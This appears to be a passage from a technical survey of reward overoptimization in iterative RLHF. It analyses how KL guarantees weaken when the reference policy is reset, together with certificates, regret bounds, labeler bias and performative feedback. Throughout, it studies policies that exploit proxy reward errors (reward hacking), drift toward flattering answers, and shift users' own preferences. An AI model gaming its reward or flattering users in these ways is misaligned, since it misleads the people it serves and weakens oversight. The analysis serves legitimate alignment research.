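A bounded proxy provides such a c. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then both r/β and the log of the normalizer lie between 0 and R_max/β, and so their difference is at most R_max/β in size. This gives:

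KL(π_T ‖ π₀) ≤ T · R_max/β

A tighter limit, (T · R_max/β)²/8, also applies to the first few rounds, because a quantity with a range of width w has a variance of at most w²/4. The two limits are equal after 8β/R_max rounds.

The linear ceiling applies to logarithms, so probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. With R_max/β = 1, each round can multiply the probability of a response by up to 2.7. A harmful behavior that appears in one of every million responses from the first policy could reach 2.2% after ten rounds, and after 14 rounds the ceiling is above 100%. The ceiling on chi-squared divergence is exp(T · R_max/β) − 1, so guarantees based on it can weaken far faster than guarantees based on KL.

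If the proxy never changes, the policy's KL divergence from the first policy has another ceiling, ln(1/p), where p is the first policy's probability of giving a response with the highest proxy reward. The policy approaches this ceiling as the rounds continue and it concentrates on those responses. This ceiling offers little protection against overoptimization, because a policy that reaches it has optimized the proxy completely.

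### Four rounds with a normal proxy

Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed under the first policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. With β = 2, solving each round exactly raises the average proxy reward by 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. When the average has risen by m, the KL divergence from the first policy is m²/2 and the chi-squared divergence is exp(m²) − 1.

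The table applies the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues, with the first policy as the base. The last two columns show what could happen to the true reward, in standard deviations of that reward.

| Rounds | Proxy gain | Sum of the rounds' KLs | KL from the first policy | Chi-squared from the first policy | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the error is harmless | True gain if the error is harmful |
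|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.28 | +0.23 | +0.40 | +0.34 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.72 | +0.27 | +0.80 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 8.49 | −0.31 | +1.20 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 53.6 | −2.99 | +1.60 | −2.63 |

After four rounds, the actual divergence is 2 nats, and the guarantee stopped applying during the third round. A developer who added up the divergences from each round would report only 0.5 nats.

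In the harmless case, the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, so the true reward rises by 0.8 for every point of proxy reward. It keeps rising by 0.4 per round for as long as training continues, even after the guarantee has turned sharply negative.

In the harmful case, the true reward of a response with proxy reward z is 0.970z − 0.085(exp(2z − 2) − 1). It rises with the proxy reward until z is about 1.9, then falls steeply. Only 3% of the first policy's responses are past that point, so the correlation between the two rewards is still 0.8. After four rounds, 55% of responses are past it. By the tighter guarantee of Liu and colleagues, the final loss of 2.63 is the largest possible after these four rounds for any true reward with this correlation.

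The two cases have the same proxy, training path and initial correlation. But if developers measured the correlation again after the first round, they would still find 0.8 in the harmless case but about 0.3 in the harmful one. After the second round, the correlation in the harmful case would be negative.

Here, the square root of the KL divergence grows by 0.354 per round and reaches 1.414 after four, so the assumption that Gao and colleagues needed, that distances add across rounds, holds exactly. The assumption fails for the three coins above, so it isn't a general rule. For an error with sub-Gaussian scale s, the KL bound allows the average error to rise by 2s at the true divergence of 2 nats. Using the sum of the per-round divergences, 0.5 nats, would incorrectly halve that limit to s.

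### Why developers move the reference

A fixed anchor limits how far a policy can improve as well as how far it can go wrong. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat whether to update the anchor as a setting that developers can adjust. With a fixed anchor, training optimizes for the best policy near the starting model. If developers update the anchor each round, training optimizes for the reward itself, and the penalty for moving away from the anchor limits only how far the policy moves in each round. In their experiments, updating the anchor gave better results on test problems of the same kind as the training problems, but they expect a fixed anchor to better preserve the model's other abilities.

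*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs, the KL penalty can come to dominate the training objective, and the policy changes less and less. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's state. The penalty stayed in place between resets because it kept training stable and discouraged overfitting to spurious reward signals.

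In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to reset the reference. They measure how many responses a policy must generate, on average, to get one with the highest possible reward. A policy that gives such a response a fifth of the time needs five attempts on average. They prove that ordinary training can cause what they call coverage collapse, in which this number becomes enormous even while the average reward rises.

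Their proof concerns REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and its relative GRPO. In the simplest version, every response has an adjustable score, and responses with higher scores are more likely. Each training step changes a response's score in proportion to:

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose an excellent response has reward 1 and probability 20%, a good one has reward 0.9 and probability 60%, and a bad one has reward 0 and probability 20%. The average reward is 0.74. The excellent response's score rises in proportion to 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052, and the good response's in proportion to 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The good response therefore gains on the excellent one because it is more common. As the excellent response gets rarer relative to the good one, its share of each update also shrinks. An exact solution would instead always improve the odds of the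 response with the higher reward.

In Theorem 2.1, Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt, where the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. Before REINFORCE gets within ε of the highest possible average reward and stays there, the probability of a best response falls to about exp(−c/√ε), for some constant c. Cutting ε to a quarter doubles the exponent. The number of training steps needed grows at least as fast as the inverse of that probability. Both results hold even with perfectly accurate gradients.

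In this problem, no KL penalty toward the starting model can both prevent the collapse and let the policy get close to the best reward. For the policy to come within ε of the best reward, the penalty must be weak, with a strength roughly proportional to ε. But a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best response has almost vanished. A stronger penalty would keep the best response common but keep the policy far from the best reward.

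Resetting the reference avoids this dilemma. Each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, reliable improvement, and the improvements accumulate according to the identity above. Theorem 3.1 covers rounds that come close to the exact solution without reaching it. If C is the average number of attempts that the first policy needs to give a best response, then after T rounds:

shortfall from the highest possible average reward ≤ β · ln(2C)/T

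For example, with C = 10, β = 1 and 20 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also guarantees that, for at least 75% of prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the first policy did.

All this requires each round, in the same example, to finish within about a millionth of a nat of its exact solution, because errors carry over from one round to the next. Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that real training commonly takes only one to four gradient steps before it collects new responses. They prove that simplified versions of PPO meet the requirement in a reasonable number of steps, growing roughly as 1/ε³, but only for policies that adjust weights on a fixed set of features. Their theory also treats each response as a single unit and does not cover tasks with many steps.

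For overoptimization, the most important assumption is that the reward being optimized is the true one. If it is a proxy, the "best responses" in both theorems are the ones with the highest proxy scores. Resets then keep those responses within reach and lead the policy to them efficiently, including any whose scores are far too high. With a flawed proxy, the stalled training that the first theorem describes could even help, by stopping the policy from finding the proxy's worst errors.

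The assumption is most reasonable when a program can check the answer, as in many math and coding tasks. It is weaker when another model does the checking. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, using a language model that could see the correct answers as the judge. The trained model's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a KL penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. The researchers didn't try resets in that test.

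### Do resets improve the true reward?

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. Much as Gao and colleagues had done, they used a large reward model in place of the true reward. They trained a proxy on the large model's preferences, then optimized policies against the proxy using GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. The table shows how often the large model preferred each policy's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries.

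| Model | Fixed KL reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The identity implies that a fixed reference with a weaker penalty should do as well as resetting the reference. But none of the fixed penalty strengths that Ackermann and colleagues tried on the smaller Pythia model matched the resets. The identity holds for exact optimization, whereas a neural network stops at a different point that depends on the path training takes.

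They think resets help by steering training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the proxy reward. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and then leveled off. If training continued after that, the gradients shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's current responses, which gave the next round a better starting point. Their mathematical argument linking flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions, but a language model chooses among discrete words, so the experiments are the stronger support.

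Resets did less well in a second test, on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. They were slightly ahead of an ordinary KL penalty at 0.5 billion parameters (17.4% against 16.9%), slightly behind at 1.5 billion (27.1% against 27.6%) and further behind at 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%). So a moving reference can improve the true reward even though it removes the guarantee, but the benefit depends on the task and model.

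### Fixed, reset, averaged and double anchors

Resetting is one of several ways to move a reference. If the proxy stays the same and optimization is exact, each method produces the first policy multiplied by an exponential. The methods differ only in the exponent, and a larger exponent moves the policy further from the first one.

| Reference in each round | Exponent after T rounds | With more rounds |
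|---|---|---|
| The first policy | r/β | Stays the same |
| The latest policy | T · r/β | Keeps growing |
| An average, with weight a on the latest policy and 1 − a on the previous reference | (1 + a(T − 1)) · r/β | Keeps growing, more slowly |
| The latest policy, with penalty β, and the first policy, with penalty β₀ | (r/β₀) · (1 − (β/(β + β₀))^T) | Approaches r/β₀ |

The third row averages log probabilities, which keeps the algebra simple. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, instead average the networks' parameters after every training step. They found that a weight of 0.5 to 0.6 on the latest policy worked best for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. With a weight of 0.6, the original model makes up only 0.01% of the reference after ten steps, so this averaging smooths the reference's movement but hardly anchors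 the policy to where it began.

Researchers applied averaging and periodic resets of the reference model to DPO and two similar methods. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers to general instructions, ordinary DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 base model to 18.2%, compared with 27.3% for DPO with averaging and 27.7% with resets. In a separate dialogue test, the policies with moving references went further from the original model, yet GPT-4 rated them higher than ordinary DPO policies at the same large KL divergence. The ratings differed little at small divergences.

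These results suggest that distance from the first policy is a poor measure of harm when the path changes, but they rest on automatic ratings, and the comparison at equal divergence used only 150 prompts. Ackermann and colleagues saw much less benefit from resetting DPO's reference in their summarization test, where the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. They suspect that resets matter less for DPO because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

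Of the moving references in the table, only the double anchor in the last row limits how far the policy can move in total. Each round pushes the policy toward high proxy reward, but the penalty toward the first policy cancels a fixed fraction of the accumulated push, so the pushes form a geometric series with a finite sum. In the normal example, adding a penalty of 1 toward the first policy to the penalty of 2 toward the latest one gives proxy gains of 0.33, 0.56, 0.70 and 0.80 after the first four rounds. The gain never reaches 1, so the correlation guarantee stays positive however many rounds there are. The policy approaches the one that a single run with a fixed anchor and β = 1 would produce.

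*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a double anchor for a different reason. A group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method doesn't assume that a single reward explains people's preferences. It looks instead for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. If the only anchor is the latest policy, training can circle around the equilibrium without settling there. A second penalty, which pulls training toward a policy called the magnet, damps the circling.

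With a fixed magnet, training settles at the equilibrium of the penalized game, which is a compromise between people's preferences and the magnet. Wang and colleagues therefore periodically replace the magnet with the latest equilibrium, and prove that the sequence converges to the equilibrium of the original, unpenalized game. Replacing the magnet removes the limit on how far the policy can move in total, just as resets do for a single reward. In their experiments, a trained preference model defines the original game, so the game has the same weakness as any other proxy.

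Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, compare the guarantees of several such methods. Nash-MD, which blends the latest policy with a fixed reference, is guaranteed to reach the penalized equilibrium but not the original one. Magnetic preference optimization is guaranteed to reach the original equilibrium eventually, but with no bound on how long that takes. Their own method gets within ε of the original equilibrium in roughly 1/ε steps. INPO's theorem assumes that every policy during training stays reasonably close to the reference. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has verified this assumption and that it would be hard to verify or enforce.

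## Does collecting new preferences each round renew the guarantee?

A single-run guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the responses that annotators compared. To address this, developers can collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model before optimizing again. The new comparisons provide evidence about the policy's current responses, so perhaps each round can have its own bound, with the latest policy as the reference, and the guaranteed gains can be added up. Such a guarantee is a round-by-round certificate, a single-run bound whose assumptions developers recheck at the start of every round.

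Collecting new preferences each round can renew the guarantee in principle. The new labels usually make the proxy more accurate, but the guarantee requires someone to know how accurate it is, and collecting labels doesn't by itself check this.

### Adding up the rounds

The correlated-proxy theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues shows what has to be known. Suppose round k starts from policy πₖ₋₁, uses it as the base policy, and ends at πₖ. The total change in true reward is the sum of the changes in each round, so the theorem's guarantees can be summed too:

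total true gain ≥ Σₖ (σₖ/rₖ) · (gₖ − √((1 − rₖ²) · χ²ₖ))

Here gₖ is the proxy gain in round k, in standard deviations of that round's proxy, and χ²ₖ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the previous one. The correlation between the round's proxy and the true reward is rₖ, and the standard deviation of the true reward is σₖ, both computed over the behavior of πₖ₋₁. The single-run version could omit σ by stating the gain in standard deviations of the true reward, but that unit changes from round to round.

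Developers can estimate gₖ and χ²ₖ without knowing the true reward. They can't do that for rₖ, and last round's value is no substitute.

In the four-round example from the previous section, the proxy never changes, so the whole benefit comes from measuring rₖ again each round. Each round raises a normally distributed proxy by 0.5 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 0.28, so a round's certificate is positive if rₖ is above about 0.35. In the harmless case, the correlation stays at 0.8, and the four certificates guarantee a total gain of 0.90, compared with an actual gain of 1.60. A single comparison with the first policy could only rule out a loss greater than 2.99. In the harmful case, the correlation falls to about 0.3 after the first round, so the second certificate is slightly negative. A developer who continues only with a positive certificate stops there, with a gain of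 0.34, and avoids the loss of 2.63 that four rounds would have caused.

But the check can mislead when the sample is small. If rewards are roughly normal, 100 expert scores are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.8 to within about 0.07. In the harmful case, a typical sample of 100 responses after the first round would give a correlation of around 0.9 when the real value is 0.3, because nearly all the damage comes from a few responses with very high proxy scores, and a sample that small usually misses the worst of them. Experts would find the problem sooner by looking at the responses with the highest proxy scores.

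The chance of a mistaken check also grows with each round. If each check has an independent 5% chance of passing a bad round, the chance that at least one of 20 bad rounds passes is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, each check needs an error rate of about 0.25%.

### Reward shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, isolate the part of the error that new preferences can reduce. They compare a policy's measured score with its value under the true objective, and split the difference into three parts. Sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. Clipping error comes from the common practice of capping extreme log ratios in the KL penalty. The third part, reward shift error, arises because the policy's responses differ from those that trained the reward model:

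reward shift error ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution, and χ² is the divergence of the current policy's prompts and responses from that distribution. This is the coverage inequality from the single-run discussion, except that the training data can now come from a mixture of many earlier policies.

New comparisons can reduce both factors. More data usually lowers L, and data from a policy close to the current one lowers χ². Tang and colleagues bound the first factor by a prompt mismatch multiplied by a policy mismatch, but new labels on old prompts don't reduce the prompt mismatch.

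The inequality also gives developers a reason to keep old comparisons. Suppose they pool equal batches from k rounds. The latest policy produced at least 1/k of the pooled responses, so no response can be more than k times as likely under that policy as in the pool, and the first factor is at most √k. If L is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, pooling also divides √L by √k. At the start of a round, the bound from pooling is therefore no larger than the bound from the latest batch alone, and it is smaller when the policies overlap.

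A small L also implies a high correlation. The best straight-line prediction of the true reward from the proxy has a mean squared error of σ²(1 − r²), which can't exceed the proxy's own error L. So if L is below σ²:

r ≥ √(1 − L/σ²)

With a typical error of 0.6 and σ = 1, the correlation is at least 0.8. If training then makes the policy's responses more similar in quality, so that σ falls to 0.7, the same error guarantees a correlation of only 0.52. The proxy would have to become more accurate to keep the guarantee at 0.8.

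Tang and colleagues point out that developers typically can't observe L from pairwise labels. Comparisons show how often the reward model agrees with annotators, but not how far its scores are from the true reward.

### Early stopping over many rounds

The early stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues permits a training step only if the proxy rises fast enough, given a limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. An appendix to their paper extends the rule to many rounds. When no step qualifies, the algorithm asks for a better proxy:

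1. Find the direction in which the current proxy rises fastest from the current policy.
2. If the proxy rises too slowly for the current θ, ask an oracle for a new proxy and a new θ, then start again.
3. Otherwise, move in that direction until the policy reaches a side of the shape formed by all possible policies, then start again.

The oracle represents an expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as human feedback. With each proxy it returns, it must give a correct upper bound on the angle between that proxy and the true reward. These bounds must shrink to zero as the calls continue.

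Proposition 6 in the paper states that the algorithm then ends at the best policy for the true reward. The proof shows that no step can lower the true reward, because every step passes the single-run test, and that the algorithm calls the oracle only finitely many times, because the shape has finitely many sides. Along a side, the steepest direction is the reward vector projected onto that side. Once the proxy is close enough to the true reward, their projections are less than 90 degrees apart on every side, so following the proxy always raises the true reward too.

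The published pseudocode can stop too early because it ends when the current proxy offers no improving direction, even if θ is still large and the true reward could still rise. To reach the true optimum, the algorithm has to keep calling the oracle until θ is small enough to rule out a better direction.

Correct limits from the oracle are enough to prevent losses, but the limits must also shrink to zero for the algorithm to reach the optimum. If the oracle could never reduce θ below 20 degrees, the algorithm would reject every step that raised the proxy at less than 34% of its maximum rate. It would be safe but might stop far from the best policy.

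No real labeling process is known to satisfy both conditions. The angle compares two rewards over all possible behavior, but labels on the latest policy's outputs provide evidence mostly about what that policy does. A finite number of labels also gives only an estimate, which is correct with some probability. More labels bring the proxy closer to the reward that the annotators' choices reflect, which may not be the true one. Karwowski and colleagues offer the algorithm as a theoretical basis for a practical method and report no experiments with it.

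### Regret bounds for online learning

Research on online learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its choices as it makes them, provides a stronger kind of guarantee. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly receives a prompt, gives a response, and observes a noisy reward for it. Each round in the paper is a single prompt and response, which is far smaller than a round of RLHF.

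Their bound limits the learner's regret, which is its total shortfall from the best policy over T queries:

regret = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)], where J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and π₀ is a fixed anchor policy. The comparison policy π* maximizes J and equals the anchor reweighted by exp(R/β). The learner is therefore compared with the policy that best balances true reward against distance from the anchor, and other policies may have a higher true reward.

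After each query, the algorithm fits a reward function to all the data so far, adds a bonus where the reward is uncertain, and reweights the anchor using this optimistic reward. With a fixed dataset, the standard advice is to penalize uncertain responses instead. Optimism is safe when new data arrives each round because the algorithm soon tries responses it overrates, receives their real reward and corrects its estimate.

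The regret is at most a constant times (1/β) · d · log(N · T), where T is the number of queries and N is the number of reward functions the learner considers. The eluder dimension, d, measures roughly how often new responses can have rewards that the learner can't predict from earlier data. Earlier bounds for this problem grew with √T. Going from 10,000 queries to a million multiplies √T by 10 but the logarithm by at most 1.5, so the bound on average regret per query now shrinks much faster.

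This limits overoptimization over any number of updates. The anchor's J equals its true reward, and J(π*) can't be lower than that. Since the KL penalty is never negative, the learner's average true reward can fall below the anchor's by no more than the learner's average regret. The argument doesn't require measuring a correlation or assuming that the anchor's data cover the important responses.

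But the guarantee depends on three other assumptions. First, the anchor must stay fixed, because replacing it changes π*, which the learner is compared with. Second, the feedback must equal the true reward apart from noise that averages out. (Zhao and colleagues analyze numerical rewards and note that known techniques extend the results to comparisons.) Third, the set of reward functions must contain the true one, which is called realizability.

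Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop the last assumption. A reward model that can only treat length as good or bad, for example, can't represent a preference for medium-length answers, however many labels it gets. Let ζ be the largest error that the best available reward function makes on any prompt and response. Up to a constant, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most:

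(1/β) · [d · log(N · T/δ) + T · ζ²]

The new term grows in proportion to the number of queries, so the average shortfall can stay at around ζ²/β instead of approaching zero, even with unlimited data.

A short calculation shows where this quantity comes from. For any policy π, J(π*) − J(π) equals β · KL(π ‖ π*). If π is the exact solution for a reward whose errors are at most ζ, then ln(π/π*) is the error divided by β, minus a number that depends only on the prompt. It therefore has a range of at most 2ζ/β, which limits the KL divergence to (2ζ/β)²/8. Multiplying by β gives:

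shortfall ≤ ζ²/(2β)

With ζ = 0.1, this is 0.005 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1, so the same flaw in the reward model can cause ten times as much loss when the penalty is ten times weaker.

The algorithm of Hong and colleagues requires ζ as an input, although they describe a way to try several values. This is the largest error on any response, including absurd ones, so it could be large even for a reward model that works well on ordinary text. Their analysis also assumes light-tailed noise, and they leave heavy-tailed errors to future work.

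### Four rounds in a small language model

Wolf and colleagues tested how retraining the reward model affects overoptimization. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human annotators, and its scores also counted as the true reward. In each of four rounds, it labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Wolf and colleagues ran every setup with eight random seeds, except one with four, and scored the policies on 2,000 new instructions.

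They varied three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds pooled; an equal sample from each round; latest round only | Pooling worked best, and sampling was slightly better than using only the latest data |
| Reward model | Latest; average score of all; lowest score of all; averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, average and lowest scores came close to pooling the data |
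| Starting policy | Supervised model; latest policy; a blend | The supervised model was the most robust start, the blend improved steadily, and the latest policy failed to recover |

With pooled data and a restart from the supervised model, the gap between proxy and true reward narrowed each round. The first round's policies had negative true reward beyond about 200 nats from the supervised model. After four rounds, true reward stayed positive even at large divergences for every way of combining the data. Pooling's advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. But pooling also gave the reward model the most labels, so the result doesn't show that old comparisons are as useful as the same number of new ones.

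When each round started from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled data the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, meaning less varied responses, which limited how much later rounds could improve the policy. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point helped on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

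The starting weights mattered because the outcome of real training, unlike that of exact optimization, depends on the path taken. The KL penalty can hardly explain the result, since its strength was 0.0001 and it subtracted only 0.02 points of reward even at 200 nats. Because the penalty was so weak and the divergences were so large, the experiment provides little evidence about whether any useful guarantee held.

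Improvements mostly leveled off after three rounds. This is unsurprising when every round starts from the same policy, because once the proxy is nearly right, each new round solves almost the same problem as the last. No setup removed overoptimization entirely. At high divergences, the distributions of proxy and true rewards moved apart again, and average scores can hide this gap.

The experiments were small partly because of the compute they required. One seed of one setup took about 35 hours on a single A100 processor, plus 18 hours of scoring. A larger policy might find reward model errors that this one missed, but a larger reward model might make fewer errors. The 160-million-parameter proxies did consistently better than the smaller ones, but these sizes span a narrow range from which to predict how models a thousand times larger would behave.

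### Larger tests and a possible feedback loop

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest multi-round record, covering 15 generations of Meta's chat models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each generation, the developers collected recent conversations and new annotations, trained reward models (the main ones with 70 billion parameters), and updated the chat model. They tested eight deployed generations on randomly chosen users for a week each. Seven increased both the breadth of engagement (by up to 8.8%) and its depth (by up to 19.4%) relative to a baseline. Over the project, the rate of following instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

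So repeated rounds can keep producing gains at scale, though one generation in eight failed to improve engagement despite fresh data. It is unclear how much the new preferences contributed, because the developers also changed the supervised training and other parts of the process. They took several precautions against flawed rewards, such as discarding comparisons between responses of very different lengths and judging candidates with a second type of reward model that they had not used in reinforcement learning.

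The user tests are the most relevant precaution because they measured the target directly instead of relying on the reward model. They resemble the fresh check in a certificate, except that they come after the round. But the target was engagement, so a model could pass every test while keeping people in conversations they later regretted.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs can also go wrong. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining. Changing the policy then affects its reward both by changing the responses and by changing the data that will shape the next reward model. Standard algorithms such as PPO account for only the first effect. The policy can exploit an error in the reward model, and feedback on the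 resulting outputs can reinforce the error. The paper calls this failure alignment collapse.

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding a penalty for the second effect. In their tests, the penalty prevented collapse in simple simulated environments and in a 1-billion-parameter language model. In small networks, they found collapse especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, which is the situation ζ describes.

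Wolf and colleagues found that retraining helped, which may be because their setup differed from the one in Gauthier and colleagues' theory. The theory assumes that the reward model is retrained only on the latest policy's outputs, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling old data and restarting the policy. They also discuss when repeated retraining settles on a stable reward model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only slightly, which they note PPO generally violates. Even a stable reward model is only the best fit to the outputs it leads the policy to produce, so it can be wrong about any others.

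### Bias that labelers share

A proxy's error has two parts:

proxy − true reward = (proxy − labelers' reward) + (labelers' reward − true reward)

The labelers' reward is the one that best describes the annotators' average choices. More labels reduce the first part, down to whatever the reward model can't represent. They leave the second part alone. If some annotators prefer formal answers and others casual ones, a larger group averages out their tastes. If nearly all of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a larger group only measures that preference more precisely. (This is true even if the policy never changes the annotators' judgment.)

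Worse, a check by the same labelers can't detect the problem. Suppose the whole difference between proxy and true reward in the harmful four-round example came from the labelers. The proxy would then have a correlation of 1 with the labelers' own judgments in every round. The four certificates would certify a total gain of 2 standard deviations while the true reward fell by 2.63. Wolf and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this kind of failure because the same model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

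*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a test in which the preference data already contained a bias. Each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts. The researchers added these rankings to the earlier data, trained a new reward model and restarted from the initial policy. In early rounds, training quickly pushed the share of biased responses toward 100%. Later rounds suppressed this increase, but response quality also improved less.

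The bias weakened because the best policy was by then giving biased responses almost every time. Most new comparisons were therefore between two biased responses and contained no evidence for or against the bias, so they diluted the older comparisons in which only the preferred response was biased. The restart probably mattered, because comparisons like these would not train the bias out of a policy that already had it.

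The same effect limits what a certificate can reveal. If a flaw lowers the true reward of every response from the current policy by the same amount, it doesn't affect the correlation. The next certificate can still be excellent, since it limits only new losses. The check before the policy acquired the flaw needed to catch it, using evidence that didn't share the labelers' bias, such as judgments from experts with more time or tests of whether the advice worked.

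If developers keep the reference policy fixed and the labelers' reward is always within b of the true reward, the earlier calculation applies with b in place of ζ. The shortfall is then at most b²/(2β), however many rounds of labels they collect. If they instead reset the reference every round, the tilts accumulate over T rounds as if the penalty were β/T. The shortfall is then at most T · b²/(2β), measured against the best policy for that weaker penalty.

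## What if the feedback is changed by the policy it judges?

None of the guarantees so far cover a true reward that changes. The earlier sections assumed that the model doesn't change what labelers like, even if labelers share a bias. But real users adapt to the answers they get. People who get used to flattering answers may start to find plain ones cold, and their ratings then train the next model.

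A single-run bound can still hold in every round if "true reward" means people's preferences at the start of that round. But each round's gain is then measured against different preferences, so the sum of the gains isn't meaningful. Suppose a dial sets how flattering a chatbot is, starting at 0, and users always want one notch more than they are used to. Their satisfaction is minus the squared distance between the dial and that ideal. Each round of training turns the dial up one notch and raises satisfaction by 1, so correct bounds for ten rounds can add up to a gain of 10. Over the same ten rounds, satisfaction falls by 80 when measured by the users' original preferences and rises by 120 when measured by their preferences after the tenth round.

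### Stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that change the data they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once each model's effect on the data counts too. Writing D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss:

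stable: θₛ minimizes E[ℓ(θ)] over θ, with data from D(θₛ)

optimal: θₒ minimizes E[ℓ(θ)] over θ, with data from D(θ)

Retraining converges to a single stable point from any start if:

ε · L/m < 1

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and m is the loss's minimum curvature. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/m. When εL/m is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

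A one-dimensional case from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows both outcomes. Suppose a model predicts how highly users will rate a type of answer. Without any influence they would rate it 1, but the model's current score adds k times that score to their rating. Retraining with squared error then gives:

new score = 1 + k · (old score)

Here the sensitivity is the size of k, and L/m is 1. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared score divides each new score by 1 + δ, which raises the threshold for k from 1 to 1 + δ.

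| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | 1.97 |
| Limit | 2 | None | 3.33 |

With k = 0.5, the stable score is twice what users would have given without influence. But at that score the model predicts their actual ratings perfectly, so checking it against them again would show no error.

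Hardt concludes, optimistically, that the ranking of the stable scores still reflects the uninfluenced ratings. This holds if the influence is equally strong for every answer, because it then multiplies all the stable scores by the same factor. But the influence may well differ between answers. The stable score is s/(1 − k), where s is the uninfluenced rating. An honest answer with s = 1 and k = 0.1 ends at 1.11, while a flattering one with s = 0.6 and k = 0.6 ends at 1.5, so retraining reverses the users' original ranking. In this example a penalty above 0.35 restores it, because the penalty shrinks the flattering answer's score more.

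Developers could also estimate the strength of the influence by comparing successive models. In the first column of scores, each change is half the previous one, so k = 0.5. Hardt notes that this method stops working if tastes or the strength of influence also change over time.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to policies that change both the rewards and the consequences of actions. In its simplest example, a policy chooses action a with probability θ, and the reward is 0.5 − εθ for action a and 0.5 + εθ for action b. Retraining leads to a stable policy that always chooses b and gets a reward of 0.5. Choosing action a with probability 1/4 would give a higher expected reward, 0.5 + ε/8, but the next retraining would replace that policy because b has the higher reward under it.

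Their convergence theorem requires a penalty on the policy's occupancy measure, and the required strength can be very large. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, and rewards that shift by 0.01 per unit change in behavior, the formula gives a penalty strength of about 76,000. If rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so much weaker penalties may work.

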